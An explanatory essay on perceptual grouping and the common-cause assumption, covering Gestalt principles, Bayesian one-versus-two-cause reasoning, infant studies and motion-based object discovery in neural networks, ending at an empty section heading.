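# Perceptual grouping by common cause and how learned models discover objects

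## Gestalt principles and the common-cause assumption

Perceptual grouping is the process of deciding which parts of an image or video belong together. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century. More recently, machine learning researchers have worked on a closely related problem, unsupervised object discovery, in which a neural network learns to divide images or videos into objects without object labels. Researchers in both fields often return to the idea that when parts of an image look alike or move together, a single thing probably made them do so.

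Suppose a brown dog trots behind a white picket fence, with a lawn all around. The eye receives light from a dozen narrow brown strips separated by white ones, with green above and below. The brown is much darker on the dog's shaded belly than along its back. Yet a viewer effortlessly sees one dog, one fence and one lawn, and may not even notice that the brown shapes are separate. Why does the viewer group the parts into these few objects, when nothing in the light marks which strips belong together?

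Max Wertheimer asked the general form of this question in 1923. Palmer and Rock (1994), in *Rethinking perceptual organization*, retell his argument that a visual system with no process of organisation would produce a jumble of separate sensations, one for each receptor in the eye. Wertheimer belonged to the Berlin school of Gestalt (roughly, "form" or "structured whole") psychology, which held that wholes, rather than elementary sensations, are the primary units of mental life. Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, trace the school's beginning to a 1912 experiment in which Wertheimer showed observers two strips of light in quick succession. With about 60 milliseconds between the strips, observers saw motion they could not tell from real motion. With slightly less, and after some repetition, they saw movement but no moving object.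 Wertheimer concluded that the mind does not build this perception from two sightings of a strip.

### The classical principles

In the 1923 paper, Wertheimer used simple displays in which only one thing varied at a time. Viewers see a row of evenly spaced dots as a single line. When some of the dots are moved closer together, viewers see pairs, an effect Wertheimer called proximity. When the spacing stays even but some dots change colour, viewers group dots of the same colour. This effect, called similarity, also occurs with size, shape and orientation. Common fate is the tendency to group elements that move in the same direction at the same speed, so viewers see a few dots sliding upwards out of the row as a separate group.

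The other two principles concern lines. Where two curves cross in an X, viewers almost always see two smooth lines passing through each other, although the figure could equally well be two bent lines touching at their corners. This is because line segments that continue each other smoothly tend to look like one line (good continuation). Closure can reverse that result. If extra strokes join the ends of the X so that it encloses two areas, viewers see a bow tie, each half of which contains a segment from each of the original lines.

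Nearly all of these principles apply at once to the dog behind the fence. Its visible brown strips are near each other and match in colour, the line of its back continues from gap to gap, and when it trots, all the strips move together.

In ordinary scenes the principles can also conflict. Brooks (2015), in *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping*, describes them as rules that hold when other things are equal, and gives the example of a dot grid where spacing favours rows but colour favours columns. Viewers find a moderate version of this grid ambiguous, but if the dots in each row almost touch, viewers see rows regardless of colour. Psychologists have used such conflicts to compare the strengths of the principles, though Brooks knew of no measurement that compared common fate with the others, despite its reputation as one of the strongest.

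Proximity is the best-measured Gestalt principle. In 1961 Oyama had people watch a four-by-four grid of dots for two minutes and hold down one of two buttons to report whether they saw rows or columns. Their preference for grouping along the shorter distance was a power function of the ratio between the two spacings. A small change in spacing matters a great deal when the spacings are nearly equal and less when they already differ. Kubovy, Wagemans and Holcombe later tested a much wider range of dot patterns and found that relative distance alone predicted the grouping, regardless of the symmetry of the whole pattern. But dots along parallel curves group more strongly than their distances predict.

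The Gestalt principles describe what people see but don't explain why similar things are grouped together. The Berlin school looked for the explanation inside the brain. Wolfgang Köhler, one of its founders, proposed that electrical currents in the visual system settle into organised patterns, much as other physical flows do, and that what people see has the same structure as those patterns. Experiments in the 1950s gave evidence against this theory, and most of the explanations vision scientists now give for the principles refer to the outside world.

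### Uniform connectedness

Wertheimer's principles describe how dots are grouped, but not how each dot becomes a unit. Palmer and Rock thought that this skipped a step. A dot on a page sends light to many receptors, and the rays from one dot are no more connected to each other than to the rays from its neighbour, so some process has to make the dot a unit before it can be grouped with others.

Under the proposed principle of uniform connectedness, a connected region with uniform visual properties, such as lightness, colour, texture or motion, tends to become a single perceptual unit. The demonstrations adapt Wertheimer's displays by adding short bars between dots. Viewers then see dumbbells, even when the bars join the dots that are farther apart, dots of different sizes, or both.

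Palmer and Rock justify the principle by noting that what people count as one object is usually a connected piece of matter that someone could in principle move as a unit. Such pieces, or at least their main parts, tend to have much the same surface all over, so uniform regions in the image are a good guide to objects and parts in the scene. Camouflage can merge an animal with its background into one region, but Palmer and Rock consider this relatively rare. Far more often, a single object yields several regions because something stands in front of it or a shadow falls across it, as happens twice with the dog. A visual system that relied on uniform regions alone would therefore err mostly by splitting objects and only occasionally by merging them, and it would still need the classical principles to group many of the regions.

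Palmer and Rock therefore proposed a sequence. The visual system detects edges, uses closed edges to mark out regions, and decides which regions are figures and which are background. The figures are the "entry-level" units, which the system can then group into larger wholes or divide into parts. A 1963 experiment by Krauskopf supports the idea that edges come early. He showed observers a red disc inside a green ring and held the border between them still on the retina, where an unmoving edge soon fades. The disc disappeared, and observers saw one large green circle. Experiments by Mack, Rock and their collaborators bear on the idea that grouping comes later. They had people judge the arms of a cross and then, on one trial, added unexpected shapes. People could report the colour, the position and roughly the number of these shapes, but in a companion experiment they could not report how the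 surrounding elements grouped by proximity, lightness or orientation.

The proposed order has drawn most of the criticism. Mary Peterson replied in *The proper placement of uniform connectedness* (1994) that, among other things, the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had already seen the need for a principle of unit formation in 1935. Peterson also argued, by Brooks's account, that a strict series of stages does not fit the evidence. For *Uniform Connectedness and Grouping in the Perceptual Organization of Hierarchical Patterns*, Ruth Kimchi ran three experiments on large shapes built out of small ones. When the patterns had only a few elements, people did represent the elements first, as Palmer and Rock would expect. In later work, however, Kimchi found that closure and the alignment of edges matter as much as uniform connectedness in the first stages, and Han and colleagues found conditions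 in which proximity may act faster. Palmer also produced evidence against part of the scheme, showing with Brooks in 2008 that when an edge moves together with the texture on one side of it, people tend to see that side as the figure. Grouping can therefore help determine what is figure and what is ground, so it does not always come after that step. Researchers still dispute the order of the stages, but they accept that people tend to see a connected, uniform region as one thing.

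### The assumption behind the principles

Brooks explains grouping by similarity on the grounds that elements that share properties may be parts of the same object, much as Palmer and Rock explain uniform connectedness. The same reasoning applies to proximity and common fate, which can be treated as similarity of position and similarity of movement, although nobody has established that the brain handles them with shared mechanisms. The physical reason is especially clear for common fate, since the strips of dog visible between the slats move alike because they are attached to each other.

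The common-cause assumption generalises these rationales. If a feature such as a colour, a texture or a direction of movement is roughly uniform across part of an image, and salient there, then one object or process probably produced it throughout that part. A feature is more salient when there is more of it and when it differs more strongly from its surroundings. Two specks of brown in a green scene could easily come from two different things, but it would take a larger coincidence for different things to produce a broad area of the same brown. On a forest floor in autumn, where everything is brown, the colour is of little use for telling which parts belong together.

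This formulation, which centres on salience, follows a reader's comment under *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how different minds come to share the meanings of words, especially adjectives. The comment's example is a landscape with angular, puffy, fluffy and smooth textures, which turn out to be mountains, clouds, trees and fields. Its example for movement is a burst of flame with rubble flying in all directions, which is most likely a single explosion. The commenter adds that the rule is not trivial, because there could be a world in which radically different things often show similar and equally salient textures at the same time.

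The usual justification for treating a uniform region as one object is that most objects have fairly uniform surfaces. This inference also requires that different things in the same scene usually look different, since otherwise neighbouring objects could match each other as closely as parts of the same object do. Palmer and Rock supply this premise when they call camouflage infrequent. Whether it is true depends on the environment, as it could hold in a meadow but fail in a warehouse full of identical boxes.

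A single object can have parts that look different, so the converse of the assumption does not hold. Palmer and Rock give the example of a pencil with a yellow body, a silver band, a red eraser, a tan tip and a black point. A system that used only the common-cause assumption would have no basis for grouping these five regions. It would need other evidence, such as that the regions touch or move together.

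In the comment, the cause can be either "a single object or a single kind of objects", which are different claims. Fluffy texture on a hillside probably comes from one kind of thing, trees, but from hundreds of them. If two brown dogs stand side by side behind the fence, their colour is good evidence for "dog" but poor evidence for "one dog". The claim about kinds is much safer, but a system that relies on it will sort a picture into grass, fence and dog without counting the dogs. The post makes a related distinction between properties that can be read from any part of a single object, such as the colour of a car, and properties that recur across separate members of a category, such as the chemistry of a mai tai. The word "process" makes the assumption broader still. Birds in formation and dancers who follow a choreographer, two of the exceptions that Palmer and Rock list for common fate,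 are not physically connected, yet their movement has a common cause. Evidence that similar regions share some sort of cause is therefore weaker than evidence that they form one object.

Some findings suggest that human grouping concerns things in the world rather than patterns of light. In 1992, Rock and colleagues showed people three sets of grey squares, with the middle set in shadow. The middle squares were cut from the same paper as those on the left, but the shadow made them send the eye the same amount of light as those on the right. People grouped them with the squares on the left. Rock and Brosgole had found a similar result for distance in 1964. They tilted a lattice of glowing beads in depth so that its columns drew together in the retinal image, and each bead's nearest neighbours in the image lay along its row. People who could see the tilt still saw columns. We would expect these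 results if grouping serves to find out which surfaces belong together. The experiments show that grouping can work on estimates of surfaces and distances, but they do not show that people assume a common cause, and Palmer and Rock allow that a cruder grouping of the raw image may happen earlier.

The common-cause assumption raises three separate questions: whether it is true of natural scenes, whether people use it, and whether neural networks use it. One could answer the first by counting, for instance by checking in many photographs how often two patches of similar texture lie on the same object. Answering the second requires displays in which appearance and cause suggest different groupings, and a record of which grouping people follow. The third is harder to answer from a good score on ordinary pictures, since a network might find the right objects for another reason, perhaps because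 its training images contained only compact shapes in single colours. The assumption could also be true and useful while a given network ignores it, or false in some setting where people still use it and make mistakes.

### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step to reduce a measure of error called a loss. In the networks discussed here, an encoder turns an image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), and in many of them a decoder turns the vectors back into an image. The reconstruction loss measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, most simply as the average squared difference between pixels. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the decoder produces 0.6, its squared difference is 0.04. The original image is the target, so nobody has to label anything. The loss also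 has no term for objects. If the vectors come to represent objects, it is because dividing the scene that way helps the network rebuild the image, or because the network's design favors that division.

A vision transformer is a widely used kind of encoder. It cuts the image into small squares called patches and assigns each patch a vector. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. In each layer, the network updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, computing the weights from the vectors themselves. A patch showing part of a dog can therefore use information from another patch of the dog on the other side of a slat.

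To compare a model's objects with the true ones, researchers use segmentation masks. A mask marks the pixels that belong to one object, and a full set of masks gives every pixel a group. The usual score for agreement between two such groupings is the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. It considers every possible pair of pixels and asks whether the two groupings agree about putting the pair together, with a correction for the agreement that chance would produce:

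ARI = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (maximum − pairs expected by chance)

Suppose that in a six-pixel image, pixels 1, 2 and 3 belong to a dog and 4, 5 and 6 to a fence. A model puts 1 and 2 in one group and the other four in another, so it wrongly groups one dog pixel with the fence. Six pixels make 15 pairs. The true grouping places 6 pairs together (three within the dog and three within the fence), the model places 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the maximum used in the formula is the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. The unadjusted score is much higher, about 0.67, because the two groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike. A model that put all six pixels in one group would have an ARI of exactly 0. A perfect match scores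 1, and a grouping worse than chance scores below 0. The ARI doesn't depend on the names of the groups, so it suits models that find objects without labels.

Large objects dominate the ARI score because they contain far more pairs of pixels than small ones. Many papers on object discovery compute ARI only over the pixels of the true objects and leave out the background, so a model is not penalized if its mask for a dog also covers half the lawn.

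## Grouping as inference to a hidden cause

A viewer who sees brown on both sides of a fence slat can't see why the two strips match and has to infer the reason. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious reasoning from sensations to their likely causes. Vision scientists now express this reasoning in terms of probability. For grouping, the natural starting point is a principle about correlations that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956.

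### Reichenbach's principle

Suppose two kinds of event, A and B, happen together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B). Suppose also that neither causes the other. Then, according to Reichenbach, they have an earlier common cause, C. This cause makes both A and B more likely, and it accounts for the whole correlation:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

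The vertical bar means "given", and the same equation must hold when C is absent. Once we know whether C happened, learning about A doesn't change the probability of B. Reichenbach called this C "screening off" A from B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a small theatre company. The leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat together. If the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill on 80% of those nights and on 10% of the others, then each is ill 17% of the time. Both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights if their illnesses were unrelated, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%. Learning that the man is ill raises the chance that the lady is ill from 17% to 43%. If we already know that the food was bad, however, her chance is 80% whether or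 not he is ill.

Reichenbach's principle is about repeated events. A correlation over many nights is evidence that some common cause exists, but it doesn't tell us that the cause was at work tonight. A viewer has only one picture and one pair of matching strips, so the principle alone is not enough. Bayes' rule covers the single case:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and for tainted food they are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Both actors are ill with probability 0.64 if the food was tainted and 0.01 if it was not, so the ratio is 64. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 64 to 9, which makes tainted food about 88% likely.

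### One cause or two

In grouping, the two hypotheses are that one object produced both patches of colour, or that two objects produced one each. A single number stands for colour here, to keep the arithmetic simple. Each object's colour is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so values near 0 are much more common than values near 30. Each patch then adds a small error of its own, with standard deviation 1, from sources such as uneven paint. If one object produced both patches, its colour screens them off from each other, because once that colour is known, only their separate errors remain.

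The calculation is easiest with the sum s and the difference d of the two patch values. If there is one object, its colour cancels out of d, leaving only the two errors, so d has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The sum contains the object's colour twice, plus the two errors, so s has a variance of 4 × 100 + 2 = 402. If there are two objects, each patch has a variance of 101, so s and d each have a variance of 202. Under either hypothesis s and d are independent, so we can find the likelihood ratio for each and multiply them.

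A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has a height at x proportional to e^(−x²/2v) / √v. The ratio in favour of one object is therefore:

difference: √(202/2) × e^(−(d²/2)(1/2 − 1/202))

sum: √(202/402) × e^((s²/2)(1/202 − 1/402))

In each pair below, the patches differ by 1. The last column assumes that one pair in ten comes from a single object, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9.

| Patch values | Ratio from difference | Ratio from sum | Combined ratio | Probability of one object |
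|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 7.85 | 0.71 | 5.6 | 38% |
| 12 and 13 | 7.85 | 1.53 | 12 | 57% |
| 30 and 31 | 7.85 | 69 | 540 | 98% |

The patches match equally well in all three rows, but the evidence for one object is almost a hundred times stronger in the last row than in the first. This is because values near 30 are rare, and one object needs only one rare draw to produce both patches, while two objects need two. Teachers reason the same way when they suspect copying because two pupils gave the same strange wrong answer. Matching right answers are weaker evidence, since pupils who both know the answer will match anyway. The ratio of 540 depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. It would be smaller if strong colours were more common.

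This makes the idea of salience from the common-cause assumption more exact. Contrast matters because a match is informative only if the alternatives look different. If the objects in a scene varied with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, like brown things on an autumn forest floor, patches at 0 and 1 would give a ratio of only 1.06. Quantity matters because each further match adds evidence. In the original example, adding a third patch at 0.5 raises the ratio from 5.6 to about 46, with three separate objects as the new alternative. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and neighbouring patches often share a shadow or a highlight, so ten patches under one shadow are much weaker evidence than ten independent matches.

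### Unlikely coincidences

Computer vision researchers made a related argument in the 1980s without a full probability model. Andrew Witkin and Jay Tenenbaum argued that some regularities in an image, such as two edges that stay parallel over a long distance, would rarely arise by accident, so a vision system should treat them as signs of real structure even before it can identify the structure. David Lowe developed the argument for line segments. Two edges that are out of line in space can look aligned, but only from a narrow range of viewpoints, so edges that line up in an image probably line up in the scene. Vision scientists call such regularities non-accidental.

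An accidental alignment is more likely when there are more chances for it to happen. Two edges at random orientations are within 5 degrees of parallel about one time in 18, which is mildly surprising for a single pair. But an image with 100 edges has 4,950 pairs, and about 275 of them would be that close to parallel by chance. Parallel edges are therefore stronger evidence of a common cause when they are also close together, because each edge has few near neighbours.

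Rarity is also only half of the likelihood ratio. To count as evidence of a common cause, a coincidence has to be reasonably likely when there is one. An angle within a few degrees of 37 is rare by accident too, but people don't treat it as a sign of structure because few processes produce edges at that angle. Many processes produce parallel edges, including sawing lumber, tree growth and road building.

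### One source or two for sight and sound

Some of the best evidence that people make this kind of comparison comes from experiments on sight and sound. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) used a laboratory version of the ventriloquist's trick. They presented a brief flash, a brief burst of noise, or both at once, each at one of five positions 5 degrees apart. Nineteen people pressed buttons to report where they saw the flash and where they heard the noise.

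The model is the two-patch example with position in place of colour. Each source has a position, most likely near straight ahead, and the eye and ear each register position with some error. The flash and sound come from either one source or two. If there is one source, the best estimate of the sound's position depends heavily on the flash, because vision is more precise. If there are two, the flash is irrelevant to the sound's position. The model's observer averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis.

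With four adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. A model that always merged the two signals did much worse. A model that always kept them apart came closer but was still clearly worse than the full model. Its advantage over the merging model fits the low prior probability of a common source, 0.28, that Körding and colleagues estimated. They inferred that number from the responses, so it is not an independent measurement of what people expected.

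The fitted errors averaged about 2 degrees for vision and 9 for hearing. With errors of this size, a flash and a sound that seem to come from exactly the same central spot are only about 1.6 times as likely under one source as under two. The ratio is low because hearing is so imprecise that even a perfect match between separate sources would not be much of a coincidence. Combined with the prior, this ratio makes a common source 39% likely.

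Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people said on each trial whether the flash and the sound had one cause. The model explained 72% of the variance in those answers. It also reproduced the odd finding that, on trials where people reported two causes, they placed the sound farther from the flash than it really was. This happens because people tend to report two causes when an error in hearing has made the sound seem farther from the flash. A model that can only move the two estimated positions closer together can't produce this effect.

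In these experiments, people's location judgements were close to those of an observer who weighs one cause against two. Körding and colleagues suggest that grouping within vision is another case of the same problem, but the experiments don't show that people treat patches of colour the same way. *Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference* extends the approach to moving visual elements.

### From two patches to a whole image

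An image has many more than two patches, and even ten elements can form groups in 115,975 different ways. Froyen, Feldman and Singh (2015), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Grouping*, treat the choice among them as a problem in statistics called mixture estimation. Imagine a list of colour measurements from a crate of apples and oranges, with no record of which fruit each one came from. A statistician would have to work out how many kinds of fruit there were, what colour each kind tended to be, and which measurements belonged to which kind, all at once. Froyen and colleagues treat an image as a mixture of this sort, in which each object is a source that scatters visual elements according to some rule. (The slots in slot attention, a neural network method for finding objects, work much like the sources in a mixture.)

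Bayes' rule gives each possible grouping a probability:

p(grouping | image) ∝ p(image | grouping) × p(grouping)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With more groups, each group can fit its elements more closely, which raises the first term on the right. The second term, the prior, usually favours fewer groups, and a parameter α controls how strongly. For two elements, the prior odds of one source over two are 1/α. Froyen and colleagues set α to 0.1 for contours (lines and outlines), so the prior odds that two dots belong together are 10 to 1.

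To avoid checking every possible grouping, their method starts with each dot in its own group. For each pair of neighbouring groups, it compares the hypothesis that one source produced all the dots with the hypothesis that more than one did. It merges the pair with the highest probability of a single source, then repeats until all the dots are in one group. The merges form a tree. Each level of the tree is a possible grouping of the image, and the method calculates its probability.

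Froyen and colleagues compared the method with data from an earlier experiment by Feldman, in which people looked at patterns of six dots and said whether they saw one smooth curve or two that met at a corner. In the method, each source is a curve with dots scattered closely around it, and the prior favours short, straight curves. For all 343 patterns, they calculated the odds of two curves against one. On a log-odds scale, these odds accounted for about two thirds of the variance in people's answers (R² = 0.67).

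Froyen and colleagues' method also handles proximity, without a separate rule for it. When dots in a grid are closer together along rows than columns, the method favours rows, and more strongly as the difference in spacing grows, as people do. With a different setting for the width of the sources, the method also divides shapes into parts, and its results account for 41% of the variance in how well people recognise parts that stick out by different amounts. By one count from 1933, Gestalt psychologists had described 114 grouping principles, so an account that derives several from one set of assumptions is attractive.

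Still, a preference for short, straight curves is close to the principles of proximity and good continuation. Froyen and colleagues chose these preferences rather than measuring them in the world. Their choice sometimes causes errors, as when the penalty on length makes the method split a long straight line of dots in two. They also say that the method can't easily handle photographs, because edge detectors give very noisy results and nobody has written suitable rules for how most natural objects produce images. The fit to human judgements can't show whether the method would find real objects, because the dots have no true grouping beyond the one people see.

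### Measuring the cues in photographs

Researchers have measured grouping cues in pictures of real scenes to find out whether the cues are reliable. *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors* (Brunswik and Kamiya, 1953) was an early attempt. Brunswik proposed that a principle such as proximity could be a useful habit because nearby things in the world tend to belong together.

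Later researchers used computers to find the edges. In *Ecological statistics of Gestalt laws for the perceptual organization of contours*, Elder and Goldberg (2002) asked people to trace the contours they saw in photographs. A program matched each tracing to a chain of short edge segments in the image. Elder and Goldberg then compared neighbouring segments on the same contour with pairs chosen at random. If a certain spacing is 50 times as common among the neighbours as among the random pairs, its likelihood ratio is 50.

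They tested proximity, good continuation and similarity of brightness. Proximity was by far the most informative, and its strength followed a power law close to the one psychologists found in experiments with dots. When suitably defined, the three cues were also roughly uncorrelated, so one can multiply their likelihood ratios as in the two-patch example. Good evidence from one cue is rarely enough. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 edge segments and only one of them comes next along a given contour. If one cue gave a candidate a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds against it would still be about 100 to 1. Ratios of 500, 10 and 2 from three independent cues would bring the odds to about even.

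Wilson Geisler and colleagues made similar measurements in 2001, recording the distance, direction and orientation of one edge relative to another on the same contour. Predictions based on these measurements closely matched how well people picked out a wavy line among scattered dashes. This connects the statistics of scenes to human grouping more directly than a model with hand-picked preferences does.

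Both studies relied on people to say which edges belonged together. In lecture slides on the method, Geisler (2006) states the central assumption that people can divide images correctly, at least in some conditions. This is reasonable for a clear photograph of a tree, where the viewer recognises the trunk and has time to look. But if people join edges because the edges are close together, their tracings will make proximity look more reliable than it is. A better check would use scenes whose objects are known independently, such as from depth measurements or the computer model that generated the pictures. Evidence about contours also doesn't establish how often two areas of matching colour or texture belong to the same object.

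### When a colour or texture summarises its object

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how different minds could arrive at the same concepts, add a second requirement to screening off. They call a hidden quantity a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that the parts of a system are independent once we know the quantity, as in Reichenbach's principle. Redundancy requires that we can work out the quantity from any one part, or, in a weaker version, that we can work it out with any one part missing. Together, the conditions mean that the quantity contains all the information the parts share and nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell accept approximate versions of both conditions. One of their examples is the colour of a car.

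In the two-patch example, an object's colour satisfies mediation exactly, because the errors are independent. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because seeing one patch reduces the standard deviation of our uncertainty about the colour from 10 to about 1.

Real surfaces don't always meet both conditions. If a shadow falls across half of a car, the panels in shadow are dark together, and the colour of the paint doesn't explain why, so mediation fails. We could add the depth of the shadow to the hidden quantity, but then redundancy fails, since a panel in sunlight contains no information about how dark the shadow is. Similarly, when an object has several colours, like Palmer and Rock's pencil, one part such as the eraser isn't enough to work out the whole colour scheme.

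Whether texture is an approximate natural latent depends on the size of the parts. A small patch of a zebra may be completely black, so it doesn't reveal that the animal is striped. A patch that covers several stripes does, so redundancy holds fairly well at that size. Mediation is harder to satisfy for neighbouring patches, because a stripe that leaves one patch usually continues into the next, and the typical width and direction of the stripes don't determine exactly where it crosses. Patches far apart on the same flank are much closer to independent given the texture. So colour and texture can both be approximate natural latents, but only for parts of a suitable size and in fairly even light.

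### Two identical cars

Even a quantity that meets both conditions perfectly may not belong to a single object. If red bodywork is visible on both sides of a wide pillar, there might be one red car behind it or two cars of the same model and colour parked end to end. With two cars, the shade of red still meets both conditions, because every panel of either car reveals it and, given the shade, the panels vary independently. The two cars even have a common cause, the paint process at the factory, but they are separate objects.

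Colour can't separate these possibilities, since identical cars would produce matching patches just as reliably as one car would. The likelihood ratio between them is 1. The earlier figure of 540 came from assuming that two objects choose their colours independently, and that assumption fails wherever things come in copies. Suppose that a fraction q of separate neighbouring objects share a colour because one is in effect a copy of the other. If R is the original likelihood ratio, the corrected ratio is:

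1 / (q + (1 − q)/R)

If q is 0.1, the ratio for patches at 30 and 31 drops from 540 to about 9.8, and no colour, however unusual, could raise it above 10. In a car park full of taxis, q is much higher, and it is higher still where an opponent copies features on purpose, as in camouflage.

A common cause can also exist without any resemblance. The Latin *duo* and the Armenian *erku* both mean "two" and come from the same ancestral language, although they sound nothing alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the evidence for shared descent is a regular correspondence, across many words, between "du" in Latin and "erk" in Armenian, which doesn't require the sounds to be similar. Similarly, the parts of a pencil look different but repeatedly appear next to each other, so someone who has seen many pencils can learn to group them.

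A viewer needs evidence other than colour to tell whether there is one car behind the pillar or two. The visible ends might be too far apart to belong to one car, or there might be too many wheels. If one end drives away and the other stays still, there are two cars.

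## Seeing objects from motion alone

Two identical cars may match in colour, but they rarely keep moving in the same way. Colour gives a viewer only one comparison because it stays the same however long the viewer watches, whereas each time two separate objects change course, the viewer has another chance to see them move differently.

Suppose anything that moves is equally likely to set off in any of eight directions. Two visible strips of one sliding object always move the same way, while two independent objects do so one time in eight. A match therefore favours one object by a likelihood ratio of 8. If the strips then turn twice and match both times, the ratio grows to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into about 57 to 1. A long, steady drift is weaker evidence than a series of matching turns, since something moving left now will probably still be moving left a second later.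 Continued drift still helps a little, because a difference in speed too small to notice at first would eventually open a gap between the strips.

Separate things in a scene sometimes move together. A gust of wind pushes all the leaves on a tree the same way. When a viewer's head turns, the whole image slides across the retina, and the common cause is the viewer's own movement. Shared motion is therefore most useful to a visual system that can distinguish the motion of surfaces in the scene from image motion caused by the viewer.

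### Infants and newly sighted people

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, suggested that surfaces that move together are probably connected, because objects rarely act on each other at a distance. To test whether infants perceive objects this way, they showed 16 infants of about four months a black rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Infants look less at a display as it is repeated, and usually look longer again when something new appears. Once an infant's looking time had halved, the experimenters removed the block and alternated between a complete rod and two pieces with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had perceived one connected rod should look longer at the two pieces.

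The infants did look much longer at the broken rod, and their interest in the complete one did not recover. Another 16 infants first watched a display in which the top piece moved while the bottom piece, out of line with it, stayed still. They then looked equally long at the two test displays, so infants don't simply prefer broken rods.

In later experiments, Kellman and Spelke kept the object still. Its visible ends had the same colour, their edges lined up, and its shape was simple, which is usually enough for an adult to see one object. The infants showed no sign of seeing it as connected. This was evidence against the Gestalt view that object perception begins with a preference for the simplest arrangement. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* reports that infants also see a connected object when it moves up and down or towards them. Kellman, Gleitman and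 Spelke (1987) found that the effect depends on the object really moving, not just on its image shifting, so infants this young can already distinguish an object's motion from image shifts like those caused by turning the head.

Early studies found no such ability in newborns, which suggested that infants might need months of visual experience to acquire it. But newborns might also fail because they can't detect the motion. In *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006) tested this with stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears at a series of separate positions instead of gliding between them. Infants with an average age of 72 hours perceived the partly hidden object as connected. In *Early development of object unity*, Valenza and Bulf (2011) concluded from further experiments that the ability works from birth "given the right conditions".

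Two-month-olds can detect the motion in some displays without perceiving a complete object. The review *The development of contour processing* reports that infants also do better when the object in front is narrow. Shared motion seems to be necessary for young infants in these displays, but they also have to combine information across the hidden gap, an ability that improves with age. All of these conclusions depend on looking times, which measure infants' perception only indirectly.

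In *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (2009), Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues studied three people in India who had been blind from birth and had recently received treatment. In still pictures, they tended to treat each patch of colour or brightness as a separate object, and they divided overlapping shapes into pieces. Palmer and Rock's account predicts such errors in a visual system that relies only on uniform regions. When the shapes moved, they grouped the pieces correctly. After 10 to 18 months of sight, they could also divide many still scenes into objects.

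This order of events fits the idea that people use motion to learn which static cues to trust, and researchers have since used motion as a training signal for neural networks. But three people are a small sample, and their eyesight remained poor after treatment, which may have made fine static cues, such as junctions between edges, harder to use.

### When no single frame shows the object

A rod behind a block is visible even when it stops moving, so isolating motion requires a display in which the object vanishes when the video pauses. In *The role of kinetic information in newborns' perception of illusory contours*, Valenza and Bulf (2007) showed newborns such a display, in which a shape had the same random texture as its background. After watching the shape move, the newborns preferred a new shape to the familiar one when both were plainly visible, which suggests that they had perceived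 the first shape from its motion.

Random-dot displays apply the same idea to whole videos. In Robert and colleagues' version, a computer takes an ordinary video, along with the motion at every point in it, and replaces the picture with scattered dots. Each dot follows the motion at its location for a few frames, then disappears, and a new dot appears elsewhere. The short lifetimes help stop dots from piling up along an object's edges, where they would reveal its outline. Any single frame looks like random scatter, but people watching the video can recognise the animals and objects in it.

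### How a motion-energy model works

To group dots by their motion, a vision system first has to measure that motion. Computer vision programs usually do this with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between two video frames. Modern methods use a deep neural network to compute a vector of learned features for each small area of both frames, then match the vectors across frames.

Motion-energy models, which vision scientists developed in the 1980s, detect motion without matching anything between frames. They treat a video as a block with the dimensions width, height and time. If a bright dot in a single row of pixels moves one pixel to the right in each frame, it occupies positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four frames. When the four rows are stacked, the dot forms a diagonal line. A filter that adds up brightness along that diagonal scores 4, while a filter for a stationary dot, which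 adds up brightness at position 1 in every frame, scores only 1. The model applies filters for many directions and speeds at every point of the video.

Next, the model squares each filter's response, so that a dark dot on a light background counts as much as the reverse. It averages the responses over a small neighbourhood to smooth out noise, a step called pooling. It also divides them by the total response nearby, so that faint and bold patterns with the same motion give similar results.

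These responses are still ambiguous, because a long edge seen through a small window reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself. If a vertical edge moves right by one pixel per frame, the object could also be moving up or down. But if a horizontal edge of the same object moves up by one pixel per frame, the object must be moving one pixel right and one pixel up per frame. The second stage of the model therefore has a unit for each of a range of velocities, and each unit combines the filter responses that its velocity would produce. This stage outputs maps of how strongly each part of the video supports each velocity.

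To find the object in the velocity maps, a separate segmentation network takes them as input and estimates whether each pixel belongs to the moving object or the background.

### Forty flow models and twelve people

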